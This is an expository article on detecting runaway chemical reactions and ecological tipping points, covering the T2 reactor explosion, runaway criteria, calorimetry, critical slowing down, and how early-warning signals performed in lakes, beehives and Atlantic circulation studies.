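CSB concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, though it could not establish which part had failed. The cooling system had no backup, and T2 ran its components until they broke. Without enough cooling, the intended reaction, which ran at about 350 °F (177 °C), heated the mixture past 390 °F (199 °C). Above that temperature, the sodium in the recipe reacts with the solvent and releases far more heat. None of the 110 laboratory tests went above 380 °F (193 °C), about 6 °C below the temperature at which the reaction that destroyed the plant begins.

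By the zero-failure bound, 174 batches without an explosion could not rule out an explosion rate of up to 1.7% per batch. Even this bound is generous, because it treats all the batches as alike although the recipe and batch size changed. More importantly, a batch with working cooling doesn't test what happens without it, so the successful batches were evidence about how often the cooling failed badly but provided almost none about the consequences. Also, the record was clean only after Batch 10.

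T2 had made 133 of the larger batches before the explosion, so the extra volume alone was not enough to cause a runaway. But it increased the energy available, and the CSB thought it had probably changed how much cooling and pressure relief the reactor needed.

### Alarms that follow the temperature

One way to get warning of a runaway is to monitor the batch's temperature. P. H. Thomas and P. C. Bowes proposed in 1961 that a batch is running away if its temperature curve bends upward (has a positive second derivative) before reaching its maximum. In 1986, Hub and Jones turned this into an alarm for working plants, adding the condition that the temperature difference between the reactor and its cooling jacket must also be increasing.

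The divergence criterion of Fernanda Strozzi and José-Manuel Zaldívar is more general. Suppose many nearly identical batches, each with a slightly different temperature and concentration, are plotted as a cloud of points. If the cloud shrinks over time, small differences between the batches are dying out, and if it swells, they are growing. The divergence is the rate at which the cloud's volume grows, relative to its size, and it equals the sum of the rates at which each variable amplifies its own deviations. In *On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques*, Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues (1999) proposed sounding an alarm when the divergence becomes positive. As *A general criterion to define runaway limits in chemical reactors* points out, a plant can estimate it from temperature measurements alone, without knowing the chemistry.

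In Semenov's equation the two alarms coincide. Differentiating it gives

d²θ/dτ² = (ψe^θ − 1) · dθ/dτ

and the bracket is the divergence. For the batch at ψ = 0.38, both turn positive after 10.9 cooling times, which leaves a lead time of 10.5. For the batch at 0.36, neither ever does. With perfect measurements this would be an excellent alarm. But when it sounds, the batch is warming by 0.33 K per cooling time, and four cooling times later by only 0.44 K. A noisy thermometer could miss the change for much of the available lead time.

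Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel (2022), in *Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor using Thermal Runaway Criteria*, tested both alarms on a simulated reaction of formic acid with hydrogen peroxide. In six runs, they let the coolant warm from 70 °C to 76 or 78 °C, starting 2,000 seconds into the batch. On average, the curvature alarm sounded 38 seconds after the fault began and the divergence alarm sounded after 65 seconds. The curvature alarm also sounded at the start of the reaction, when nothing was wrong, because a reaction that is just starting also bends the curve upward. It uses a second derivative, which magnifies noise, and filtering out the noise delays the alarm. Kouhili and colleagues therefore preferred the slower divergence alarm for use in plants. Six simulated faults are too few to estimate an error rate for either alarm.

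Divergence can miss a real runaway or give a false alarm. Because it is a sum, a large negative term can hide a positive one. Copelli and colleagues showed that terms from a reactor's temperature controller can do this and keep the alarm from sounding during a runaway. To prevent this, they counted only the terms that affect heat production. Kähm and Vassiliadis (2018), in *Thermal stability criterion integrated in model predictive control for batch reactors*, found that even with only the heat-related terms, divergence was positive in simulated batches that were still under control. They judged it unsuitable for most batch reactions without a correction.

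Measuring such errors requires knowing which batches really ran away, and engineers don't agree on a definition. Kummer (2020), in *Development and application of thermal runaway criteria*, compared a set of criteria by counting a case as a runaway if more than half of them classified it as one. This measures how often a criterion disagrees with the majority, but the majority can be wrong, since criteria built on similar ideas can share a mistake. Kummer concluded that there is no best or worst criterion. One problem is that general criteria don't account for how much heat a given reactor can withstand. Kummer, Varga and Abonyi (2019), in *Genetic programming-based development of thermal runaway criteria*, used a search algorithm to construct criteria that include the maximum allowable temperature. These gave earlier and more accurate warnings than the standard criteria on the reactors they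 were built for.

Machine learning has not solved the problem. *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) compared eight methods for predicting rare transitions in a simulated continuous reactor. Nearest neighbors and deep neural networks gave clearly fewer false and missed alarms than the other six. The weaker methods risked producing more alarms than operators could handle, which causes operators to miss real ones.

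### Measuring the reaction beforehand

The other approach is to find out what the reaction can do before running it at full size. Engineers test a few grams in a calorimeter with a small, well-insulated cell, which loses so little heat that the sample behaves like the middle of a large tank. They use it to answer two questions about what would happen if cooling failed completely.

The worst-case temperature is the process temperature plus the warming that the unreacted ingredients could still cause. If all the heat stays in the mixture, that warming equals the heat left to release per kilogram divided by the specific heat. If the worst-case temperature exceeds the temperature at which another, more violent reaction begins, the first reaction can set off the second. At T2, the second reaction began 22 °C above the process temperature.

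The time to maximum rate is how long people would have to respond. With no cooling, Semenov's equation reduces to dθ/dτ = ψe^θ, and the time left is 1/(ψe^θ) cooling times. In ordinary units this is

t = cRT²/(qE)

where c is the specific heat and q is the heat released per second by each kilogram at temperature T. The stable batch at ψ = 0.36, resting 8.2 K above its coolant, would explode 1.2 cooling times after losing its cooling. At ψ = 0.1, the same failure would leave about nine. Both batches would have flat temperature records, so no alarm based on the curve could show the difference until the cooling had failed. Engineers often quote TD24, the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours. Moukhina and Xu (2022), in *Thermal Risk Assessment in Chemical Processes*, describe ways to estimate it for the instrument maker NETZSCH.

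After the T2 explosion, CSB ran twelve such tests with commercially available equipment. In a sealed cell, less than 50 grams of T2's normal recipe reached 1,222 °F (661 °C), heating at up to 1,300 °C per minute, and burst the cell. A few days of calorimeter testing could have revealed this hazard, which 110 laboratory batches and 174 full-scale batches had not. CSB also calculated that no pressure relief device set at T2's 400 pounds per square inch was likely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A device set at 75 pounds per square inch would probably have vented the mixture in time.

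However, the results depend on the test setup. The same recipe reached more than 1,500 pounds per square inch in sealed cells but less than 100 in open cells, where solvent evaporated and carried heat away. An investigator who ran only the open tests would have seen the second reaction but badly underestimated it. Measurements also cover only the recipe tested. Another company in CSB's report, MFG Chemical, tried three batches in a 30-gallon reactor, changed the recipe for its 4,000-gallon one, and had a runaway reaction on the first full-scale batch.

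Companies still skip this step. In November 2024 a Givaudan reactor making caramel coloring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers and seriously injuring three. According to Insurance Journal's *Runaway Reaction Likely Caused Fatal Explosion at Food Color Plant in Ky* (2025), CSB's tests showed that the mixture, and even the sugar alone, could undergo a runaway reaction at the reactor's normal temperatures and pressures. CSB chairperson Steve Owens said Givaudan had not recognized this possibility (AIHA, 2026). CSB recommended that Givaudan's caramel plants have outside laboratories test how their sugar ingredients react.

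Accurate measurements can still mislead when they are used in the wrong equation. Ball and Gray (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, re-examined published operating conditions for making nitroglycerine in a continuous reactor, where ingredients flow in and product flows out. Earlier researchers had followed Semenov in balancing heat production against cooling to find steady temperatures. But Semenov's theory has only one variable, temperature, and a system with one variable cannot oscillate. When Ball and Gray let the concentration vary as well, their simulations showed steady states turning into violent temperature swings. Colder coolant could trigger these swings because it slows the reaction, so unreacted material builds up and then reacts in a burst. An operator who turned up the cooling in response to a worrying temperature could therefore push such a reactor into the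 unstable region. For the explosive RDX, the simulated swings peaked at 317 K, well above the roughly 300 K at which heat-releasing side reactions take over.

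## Why systems near a tipping point recover more slowly, and when they do not

Ecologists can rarely write down the equation that governs a lake and measure most of its terms, as chemical engineers can for a reactor, so they have looked for warning signs that can be detected from a record of the lake's behavior alone. The best-known sign is based on critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears certain tipping points. A few lines of algebra show why this happens and when the warning fails.

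### A lake with two stable states

Most shallow lakes are naturally clear and full of underwater plants. When nutrients such as phosphorus wash in from farms and towns, the water often stays clear for a long time. Then, past a critical nutrient level, it abruptly turns murky and most of the plants disappear. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains this by a feedback between the plants and the water. Plants keep the water clear by taking up nutrients, holding down sediment and sheltering tiny algae-eating animals from fish. Clear water in turn lets in the light that plants need. Murky water also maintains itself, because without plants the fish eat those animals and stir up sediment as they feed.

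At intermediate nutrient levels a lake can therefore be in either of two alternative stable states, depending on its history. With round numbers for the constants, the minimal model that Scheffer and colleagues give is

dx/dt = L − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

Here x is the turbidity, L is the nutrient load flowing in, and −x is the natural removal of nutrients. The last term is nutrient recycling inside the lake, which is close to zero in clear water and rises steeply around x = 1. In one unit of time, removal alone would reduce the lake's turbidity by 63%.

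For loads between 0.389 and 0.660, the model has a stable clear state, a stable turbid state and an unstable state between them. The unstable state is the edge, and a lake pushed past it becomes turbid. As the load rises, the clear state and the edge move toward each other, and at 0.660 they meet and vanish. This is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a point at which steady states appear, disappear or change their stability. The turbidity then climbs from 0.77 to 1.64 with no further increase in the load. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) point out that at the threshold a tiny change in conditions is enough to cause such a shift, without a large external shock.

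Reducing the load to just under 0.660 does not bring the clear water back, because the turbid state remains stable until the load falls to 0.389. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the plants collapsed around 1970 and returned only at much lower phosphorus levels. Managers can sometimes restore clear water without lowering the load that far by removing most of the fish once, which pushes the lake back across the boundary between the two states. Experiments on whole lakes show that the water can then stay clear if the nutrient level isn't too high.

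Shallow lakes may be unusual in having alternative stable states. Capon (2015) reviewed 135 papers about freshwater ecosystems, chosen because their titles or keywords suggested sudden change. Even this favorable sample contained little evidence of alternative stable states, except in some shallow temperate lakes.

### Why recovery slows

A small deviation d from the clear state shrinks at the rate λd, where the recovery rate λ is 1 minus the slope of the recycling term. In very clear water that slope is almost zero, so λ is about 1. As the load rises, the slope increases and recycling cancels more of the removal. At the fold, recycling cancels all of the removal, so λ is zero and the lake no longer recovers.

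Real lakes also get random disturbances from wind, rain and animals. If someone measures the lake at regular intervals, the deviations follow

d_(t+1) = a · d_t + noise

where a = e^(−λΔ) and Δ is the time between readings. The number a plays the same role as the loop gain in a training loop, with random disturbances added. Three things happen as a approaches 1.

- Recovery slows. A deviation takes 1 step to halve if a is 0.5, 6.6 steps if a is 0.9, and 13.5 steps if a is 0.95.
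- Each reading becomes more like the one before. The correlation between consecutive readings is the lag-1 autocorrelation. To find it, multiply the equation by d_t and average. The noise is unrelated to d_t and drops out, which leaves a times the variance, so the correlation is exactly a.
- The variance rises. If the noise has variance s² and the deviations have a steady variance V, then V = a²V + s², and so V = s²/(1 − a²). For a = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, this is 1.33, 5.26 and 10.26 times s².

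The variance rises even though the disturbances are no larger than before, because the lake is still recovering from old ones when new ones arrive. Solving the lake model at several loads gives these figures, with readings one time unit apart:

| Nutrient load | Turbidity in the clear state | Extra turbidity that would tip the lake | Recovery time (1/λ) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
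| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.659 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 8.5 | 0.89 |

Most of the slowing happens near the tipping point. Between loads of 0.40 and 0.60, the recovery time rises by little more than a third, while the disturbance needed to tip the lake shrinks by more than 60%. So a lake can become much easier to tip before its recovery slows noticeably.

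### Getting a warning from a single record

Someone who has only a record of turbidity must estimate these quantities from it. The usual method is to compute the autocorrelation and variance within a moving window, often half the length of the record, that advances one reading at a time. A sustained rise in these statistics is the warning. Analysts often measure the rise with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a statistic only rises, −1 if it only falls, and near 0 if it has no trend.

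Before that, they usually remove the slow trend in the data, a step called detrending. If turbidity is creeping upward, neighboring readings resemble each other even when the lake recovers quickly, so the trend alone can produce a false warning. But a trend line that follows the data too closely also removes the fluctuations they need to measure.

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, tried this on a simulated resource under increasing grazing. Grazing passed the threshold at about step 956 of 1,000, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. In the record before the collapse, autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.94. To test whether chance could explain this, they generated 1,000 artificial records that fluctuated similarly but had no threshold ahead. At most one in a thousand had such a strong trend. The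 rise in standard deviation was less convincing because about 7% of the artificial records matched it.

Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, should also change near a threshold, because a system pushed toward the edge moves slowly there and so stays longer. In this record, the change in skewness was no larger than chance would produce.

When the noise is strong, a system may jump to the other state and back several times before settling there, which ecologists call flickering. In a second simulation of 10,000 steps, with stronger noise, these jumps became more frequent after about step 2,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell because the resource was by then spending most of its time in the collapsed state, not because it was recovering. Flickering is also of limited use as a warning when even a brief visit to the other state does serious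 harm.

### Three routes to a transition

So far the lake has tipped because a slowly rising load reached the fold. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this bifurcation-induced tipping and distinguish it from two other routes. In noise-induced tipping, a chance disturbance pushes the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to follow its moving stable state.

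At a load of 0.50, the model lake recovers almost as quickly as a pristine one. But a storm that stirs up enough sediment to add 0.50 to the turbidity would tip it, and earlier readings don't show that the storm is coming. At best, they could show how large a storm the lake can withstand, though slowing recovery doesn't measure this directly. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) compares two settings of a system with a warm stable state. From one to the other, the recovery time roughly doubled and the distance to the edge halved. The paper treats these as separate findings, one about recovery and the other about escape.

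Rate-induced tipping is less intuitive, but Ashwin and colleagues give an example simple enough to solve by hand. Let y be the system's position relative to a reference point that moves at a constant speed r. Then

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

where μ is a fixed positive number. If r is zero, there is a stable state at y = −√μ and an edge at y = +√μ. Between them, the system moves toward the stable state at a speed of μ − y², which is never more than μ. If the stable state moves away faster than that, the system cannot keep up, and it eventually crosses the edge. Yet if the conditions stopped changing at any moment, the recovery rate near the stable state would be 2√μ, exactly as it was at the start. The stable state never weakens, so there is no loss of stability for the classic signals to reveal.

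A small increase in speed can make a safe change dangerous. In a simple climate model, Ashwin and colleagues shifted the parameters smoothly from one set of values to another. The temperature returned to its stable value when the speed of the shift was 0.18 per year, but ran away at 0.19. Rate-induced tipping can also happen without a second stable state. In the "compost-bomb" instability, fast warming makes peat soil heat itself through decomposition, although the soil would settle at a stable temperature under any fixed climate.

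An exception occurs when r rises slowly toward μ. The system's recovery relative to its moving stable state then slows, and Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work. But only bifurcation-induced tipping reliably involves a gradual loss of stability, and even then the signals may not show up in the data.

### What the theory assumes

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind warnings based on slowing down and notes that it is often unclear how to check them. One is that the condition driving the system changes slowly compared with recovery, and in a consistent direction. The requirement of slow change gets harder to satisfy near the fold, because recovery slows there and a load that rises at a steady pace eventually rises too fast for the lake to keep up.

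Even in a system that meets this requirement, the timing of the transition is difficult to predict. Near a fold, λ² falls linearly as the load rises, so one could estimate λ from the autocorrelation and extend the line for λ² to zero. In the lake model, a line through the values at loads of 0.60 and 0.65 reaches zero at 0.665, close to the true threshold of 0.660. A line through the values at 0.50 and 0.60 reaches zero at 0.75, which is two and a half times as far from 0.60 as the true threshold, because the relationship is linear only close to the fold. At a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillations, λ itself falls linearly, so the analyst must also know which kind of threshold is coming.

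The noise must be small, and its statistical properties must not change. If a stays at 0.5 but the disturbances double in size, the variance rises to 5.33 times the original s², almost the same as if a had risen to 0.9 with the disturbances unchanged. Dakos and colleagues point out that growing noise raises the variance but not the autocorrelation, which is a good reason to require both to rise. However, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that both can rise in a linear system, which has no tipping point, if successive disturbances are correlated and their pattern changes over time.

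Early warning signals also depend on which variable people measure. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that the usual signals sometimes appear only very close to the threshold, even though the mechanism of tipping is the same. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases where one system drives another and a warning is possible for the upstream system but not the downstream one. A sudden change upstream can push the downstream system over its threshold faster than any slow trend would suggest.

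Finally, readings must be frequent compared with the recovery time. At a load of 0.65, the model lake has an autocorrelation of 0.71 for readings one time unit apart, but only 0.03 for readings ten units apart, because it has almost fully recovered from each disturbance before the next reading. Dakos and colleagues note that many monitoring programs deliberately space their readings to avoid autocorrelation, which removes the information this method uses. A training loop that developers measure once per round could have the same problem, and could also provide too few readings.

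*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) cites real examples of abrupt shifts with no detectable warning, and of warnings before gradual changes that never led to tipping. A flat autocorrelation is therefore weak evidence of safety unless there is independent reason to think the assumptions hold.

### Signals without slowing down

The statistics can also change for reasons unrelated to recovery. *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics* (Evers, Borsboom and colleagues, 2024) simulated four competing species and changed how strongly they competed. The simulation had no random disturbances for the species to recover from, although the researchers added measurement noise afterwards. Warning signals still appeared before many of the 16 transitions they studied.

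Most of these systems were already oscillating or behaving chaotically, so their ordinary motion could change before the transition. Population cycles might grow, which raises the variance. The populations might also cycle at a different speed, or spend more time in the region they would occupy after the transition. The best statistic was the height of the largest peak in the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. For almost every type, it distinguished nearly perfectly between runs with and without an approaching transition.

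No other statistic worked as generally. Many rose before some transitions and fell before others, so someone watching only for increases would miss some warnings. Nearly all the statistics gave very late warning of the fold.

### Detectors that learn from examples

If no single statistic works for every system, a neural network might learn a combination of statistics that works better. Real transitions are too rare to provide enough training data, so researchers train the network on simulated ones and hope that what it learns carries over to other systems.

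An early test gave mixed results. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, Dylewsky (2022) trained a network on a standard physics model of a magnet and measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen case with a transition higher than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network scored as high as 0.94 on a vegetation model and 0.97 on a sea-ice model. On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, its scores ranged from below 0.50 to 0.90. Some of those shifts may have had no tipping point behind them, and so nothing to detect.

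Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, tested this more systematically by training detectors on one or more of three simulated systems and testing them on each. Accuracy ranged from chance to nearly perfect. Detectors trained on a vegetation model worked well on the stochastic Ginzburg-Landau system, but those trained on Ginzburg-Landau did much worse on vegetation. One explanation is that both systems show the same warning signs, but the signs are stronger in Ginzburg-Landau, so detectors trained on it learn to ignore weaker ones. The paper suggests including systems with faint or brief signals in the training data. On unfamiliar systems, the detectors gave useful warnings at most about 200 time steps ahead, much less than on familiar ones.

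Flickering seems to transfer somewhat better. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a network on 4,000 simulated records and tested it on six new simulated systems. For comparison, they included records in which the noise grew for a while but no threshold was near. Variance barely distinguished these from real flickering (AUC about 0.5 in most cases), while the network did much better on all six systems. The network also detected flickering in three real records, one of ancient climate and two of dormice entering hibernation. But it missed it in two other dormouse records, possibly because the spacing of the temperature spikes was unlike anything in its training data.

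Detectors transfer less well between different routes to tipping. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2021 detector that other researchers had trained on bifurcations. The detector's AUC was 0.70 on simulated folds but only 0.35 and 0.10 on two cases of rate-induced tipping. An AUC of 0.10 means the detector usually ranked the safe runs as more dangerous than the runs that tipped. Reversing its scores would have made it quite accurate in that case, but nobody could know to do that without first seeing how the system tips.

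Their own detector, TipPFN, can use example runs from the system being tested. On rate-induced tipping in a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, its AUC was 0.26 with no examples, 0.78 with one and 0.91 with two. On the compost-bomb model, however, two examples lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.67. Examples are also hardest to get for a system that has never tipped. Simulated runs can sometimes replace real ones, and in a test on water-flea populations they worked even better. But building a good enough simulation requires much of the knowledge about the mechanism that ecologists hoped they wouldn't need.

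## How early-warning signals have performed in real ecosystems

Ecologists have tested early-warning signals on lakes they deliberately pushed toward a transition and on decades of routine monitoring records. The signals did well in most of the lake experiments but badly in most of the monitoring records.

### Experiments on whole lakes

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in northern Michigan used to be two basins of one hourglass-shaped lake. As *Time scale of resilience loss* explains, an earthen dike now separates them, so researchers can change Peter Lake and compare it with the unaltered Paul Lake.

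In early 2008 Peter Lake was full of small fish and had only 39 adult largemouth bass. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added 12 bass that July and another 30 the following summer (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). Bass eat small fish, which eat the tiny animals that graze on algae, so the researchers expected the added bass to affect the algae too. The bass bred, and by August 2010 small fish were about as scarce as in Paul Lake, where bass had dominated all along.

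The team used sensors to measure chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In July 2009 the recovery rate in Peter Lake fell almost to zero and the autocorrelation rose almost to one. The variance was at times far higher than in Paul Lake. These signals appeared more than a year before the new food web was fully in place. But Carpenter and colleagues write that the transition was already underway by then, so this was partly early detection and not purely a forecast.

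Later experiments used fertilizer to cause algal blooms. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six lake-years (a lake-year is one lake followed for one season). Blooms occurred in five of them, and in all but one instance at least one indicator gave a warning before the algae peaked. The warnings came 1 to 61 days ahead, and larger blooms produced more of them. In one such experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients after the indicators gave a warning, which reversed the transition to a sustained bloom. This is good evidence that a warning can leave time to act, at least when people control the cause.

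Success also depends on how often the signals give false alarms in lakes where nobody is adding nutrients. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* combines results from several of these experiments. Alarms based on standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in lakes being pushed toward a bloom as in lakes that were not. Alarms based on autocorrelation were not more frequent in the pushed lakes for any of the variables measured, even though the theory of slowing down predicts that both statistics should rise.

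### Decades of monitoring records

*Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) examined 126 records of 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records averaged 39 years. The team looked for turning points, where a population's long-term trend changed, and checked whether variance or autocorrelation had risen in the ten years before.

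For variance, 170 cases had a warning, a turning point or both. Only 16 of these (9%) had a warning followed by a turning point. Another 53% were false alarms, and 38% were turning points without a warning. So variance gave a warning before about one in five turning points, and about 15% of its warnings were correct. Autocorrelation did slightly better, with 19 correct warnings in 152 cases.

Burthe and colleagues also tested whether warnings and turning points were linked more closely than expected by chance. Two of the 35 records with turning points showed such a link, one for an alga and one for pike. Testing two indicators on 35 records at the usual 5% level would produce three or four such results by chance.

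In defense of the indicators, many of the turning points may not have been tipping points, since a population can simply stop growing. Allen and Birge write in *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems* that it remains unclear whether these changes were true regime changes. Burthe and colleagues included milder changes because models predict the same signals before them. Their survey is therefore strong evidence against applying the indicators to whatever population records are available, but weaker evidence about real tipping points.

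In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues tested four indicators on 16 records from five lakes where experts had good reason to think a tipping point was involved. Each record ended just before an abrupt shift. At least one indicator changed as predicted in 14 of the 16 records, slightly fewer than the 15 we would expect if each indicator were an independent coin toss. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five records, when coin tosses would give four. Only three of the 64 trends stood out clearly from those in artificial records with no transition ahead. Even in Lake Veluwe, the Dutch lake whose plants collapsed around 1970, all four indicators failed on one measure of how murky the water was.

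Marten Scheffer, who helped develop the theory, accepted much of this. He told Resource (2017) that a shift can never be predicted because chance is also involved, and that his group now speaks of "indicators of resilience" instead of early warnings. That claim is more modest but harder to test, because a monitoring record doesn't directly show how resilient a lake was.

The third survey, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023), covered plankton in nine lakes around the world. It used 44 records that led up to a probable tipping point and 242 that did not, which made it possible to measure false alarms. The best approach, which combined the records of several kinds of plankton, was right 71% of the time on yearly data, but the uncertainty range was 47% to 87%, so it may have been no better than guessing. The classic method,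 which follows a single record with a moving window, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data. These figures probably overstate the methods' accuracy, because the team had first chosen the data processing that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognize approaching transitions. On monthly data it correctly classified 92% of the records with a transition ahead but only 20% of those without, so it predicted a transition for most records of both kinds. A version that used rescaled data missed most transitions, correctly classifying 12% of the records with one ahead and 77% of those without.

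### Why the experiments did better

Carpenter and colleagues say that their experiment created "ideal conditions" for detecting warnings. They knew what was driving the change because they were causing it, and they increased that driver slowly compared with how fast plankton respond. They could also use Paul Lake for comparison, since a storm or heat wave that disturbed the algae would have affected both lakes. Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a transition. A developer with a single training loop also has nothing to compare it with, unless it runs a second loop.

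Sampling frequency also differed. Gsell and colleagues had fortnightly or monthly data on algae that reproduce within days, so most of the recovery from a disturbance may have happened between samples. They found no link between sampling interval and signal failure, but all their intervals were long.

Perhaps the most important difference is that many of the monitored lakes may never have been near a tipping point. O'Brien and colleagues studied the plant-like and animal plankton separately in each of their nine lakes. They found a shift that looked like a true tipping point in only four of these 18 groups. Indicators based on slowing down can't be expected to work for the other 14, but a lake manager doesn't know beforehand which kind of lake they have.

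These explanations suggest that the indicators would work if people had a known cause, a control group, frequent readings and a real tipping point. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the indicators on honeybees under conditions close to these. Of ten hives in northern Italy, five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes, and three mathematical models of bee colonies implied that collapse should follow a loss of stability.

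Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in colonies that survived. The AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, with an AUC of 0.66. The team then set an alarm on that average, at the level that best separated surviving colonies from collapsing ones in the same data. With daily readings, the alarm went off for all five surviving colonies but only three of the five that collapsed, and with 20-minute readings it went off for all ten.

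Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but the study suggests why good conditions weren't enough. Temperature was a poor guide to colony strength, and successive disturbances were correlated, which can obscure the signals. The record was also too short. When Proverbio and colleagues simulated a colony, the warnings became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data.

Monitoring a variable close to the problem seems to help. Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied eight US lakes in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*. Indicators based on estimates of how much the lakes' organisms grow and respire detected 86% of blooms, but direct measurements, particularly of water temperature and chlorophyll, were the main warnings.

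### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen extrapolated warning signals from historical data and estimated that the circulation would reach a tipping point between 2025 and 2095, most likely around 2057. There is no control to compare the Atlantic with, so critics have concentrated on the method.

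Ben-Yami and Boers (2024) concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping time, and that any similar extrapolation would have the same problem. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) responded directly to the Ditlevsens' paper in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, and also concluded that historical data can't be used to reliably predict when the circulation might collapse.

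Others think the warning deserves attention even without a reliable date. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf told the Science Media Centre that several approaches suggest a tipping point is closer than scientists thought a few years ago. He also said that people would want to rule out this risk with 99.9% confidence. That is a sound argument for caution, though agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share assumptions.

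Climate models can partly replace the missing control. In *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, Boers (2026) looked for slowing down in a sea-surface temperature index from 27 models covering 1850 to 2014. None of the models showed it, although the real ocean does. Boers, who also worked on both critiques, infers that the real signal probably comes from a change in the circulation, because nothing else in the models produces it. This is evidence that the signal is not a false alarm, but the cause could still be something that all the models leave out.

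In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic Ocean circulation. They broadly agreed that it will weaken as the climate warms and that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", partly because of false alarms (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*).

### Testing only on systems that collapsed

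Many apparent successes come from studying systems already known to have collapsed. For example, the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes lake sediments with signs of flickering years before the water turned murky. We can't learn from such a case how often lakes flicker and then stay clear.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes the mistake of treating the share of collapses that had a warning as the share of warnings that lead to a collapse. The paper compares this to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. In *People v. Collins*, an expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched.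 But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match too, and California's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also produce false warnings. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching. By chance, 266 out of 1,000 collapsed. Just before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation.

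To collapse by chance, a population has to take an unlucky series of steps in the same direction. Each value is then close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and the values move far from the average, which raises the variance. Both rise even though the population hasn't become slower to recover. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), points out that any large excursion can have this effect, even one that ends in recovery. So someone who saw the pattern in real time couldn't conclude that a collapse was likely.

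Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the problem because researchers keep every run, including those in which nothing happens. A method that fitted a model of an approaching tipping point also gave no false warnings in the 266 collapses, though they caution that the problem could still affect it.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm can usually be made more sensitive, but it will then give more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this trade-off on three data sets: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory, and an ice-core record from before a glaciation. For each, they fitted a stable model and a model approaching a tipping point, then generated 500 artificial records from both.

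| Data set | Transitions that variance detects at 5% false alarms | False alarms when variance detects 90% of transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 93% |

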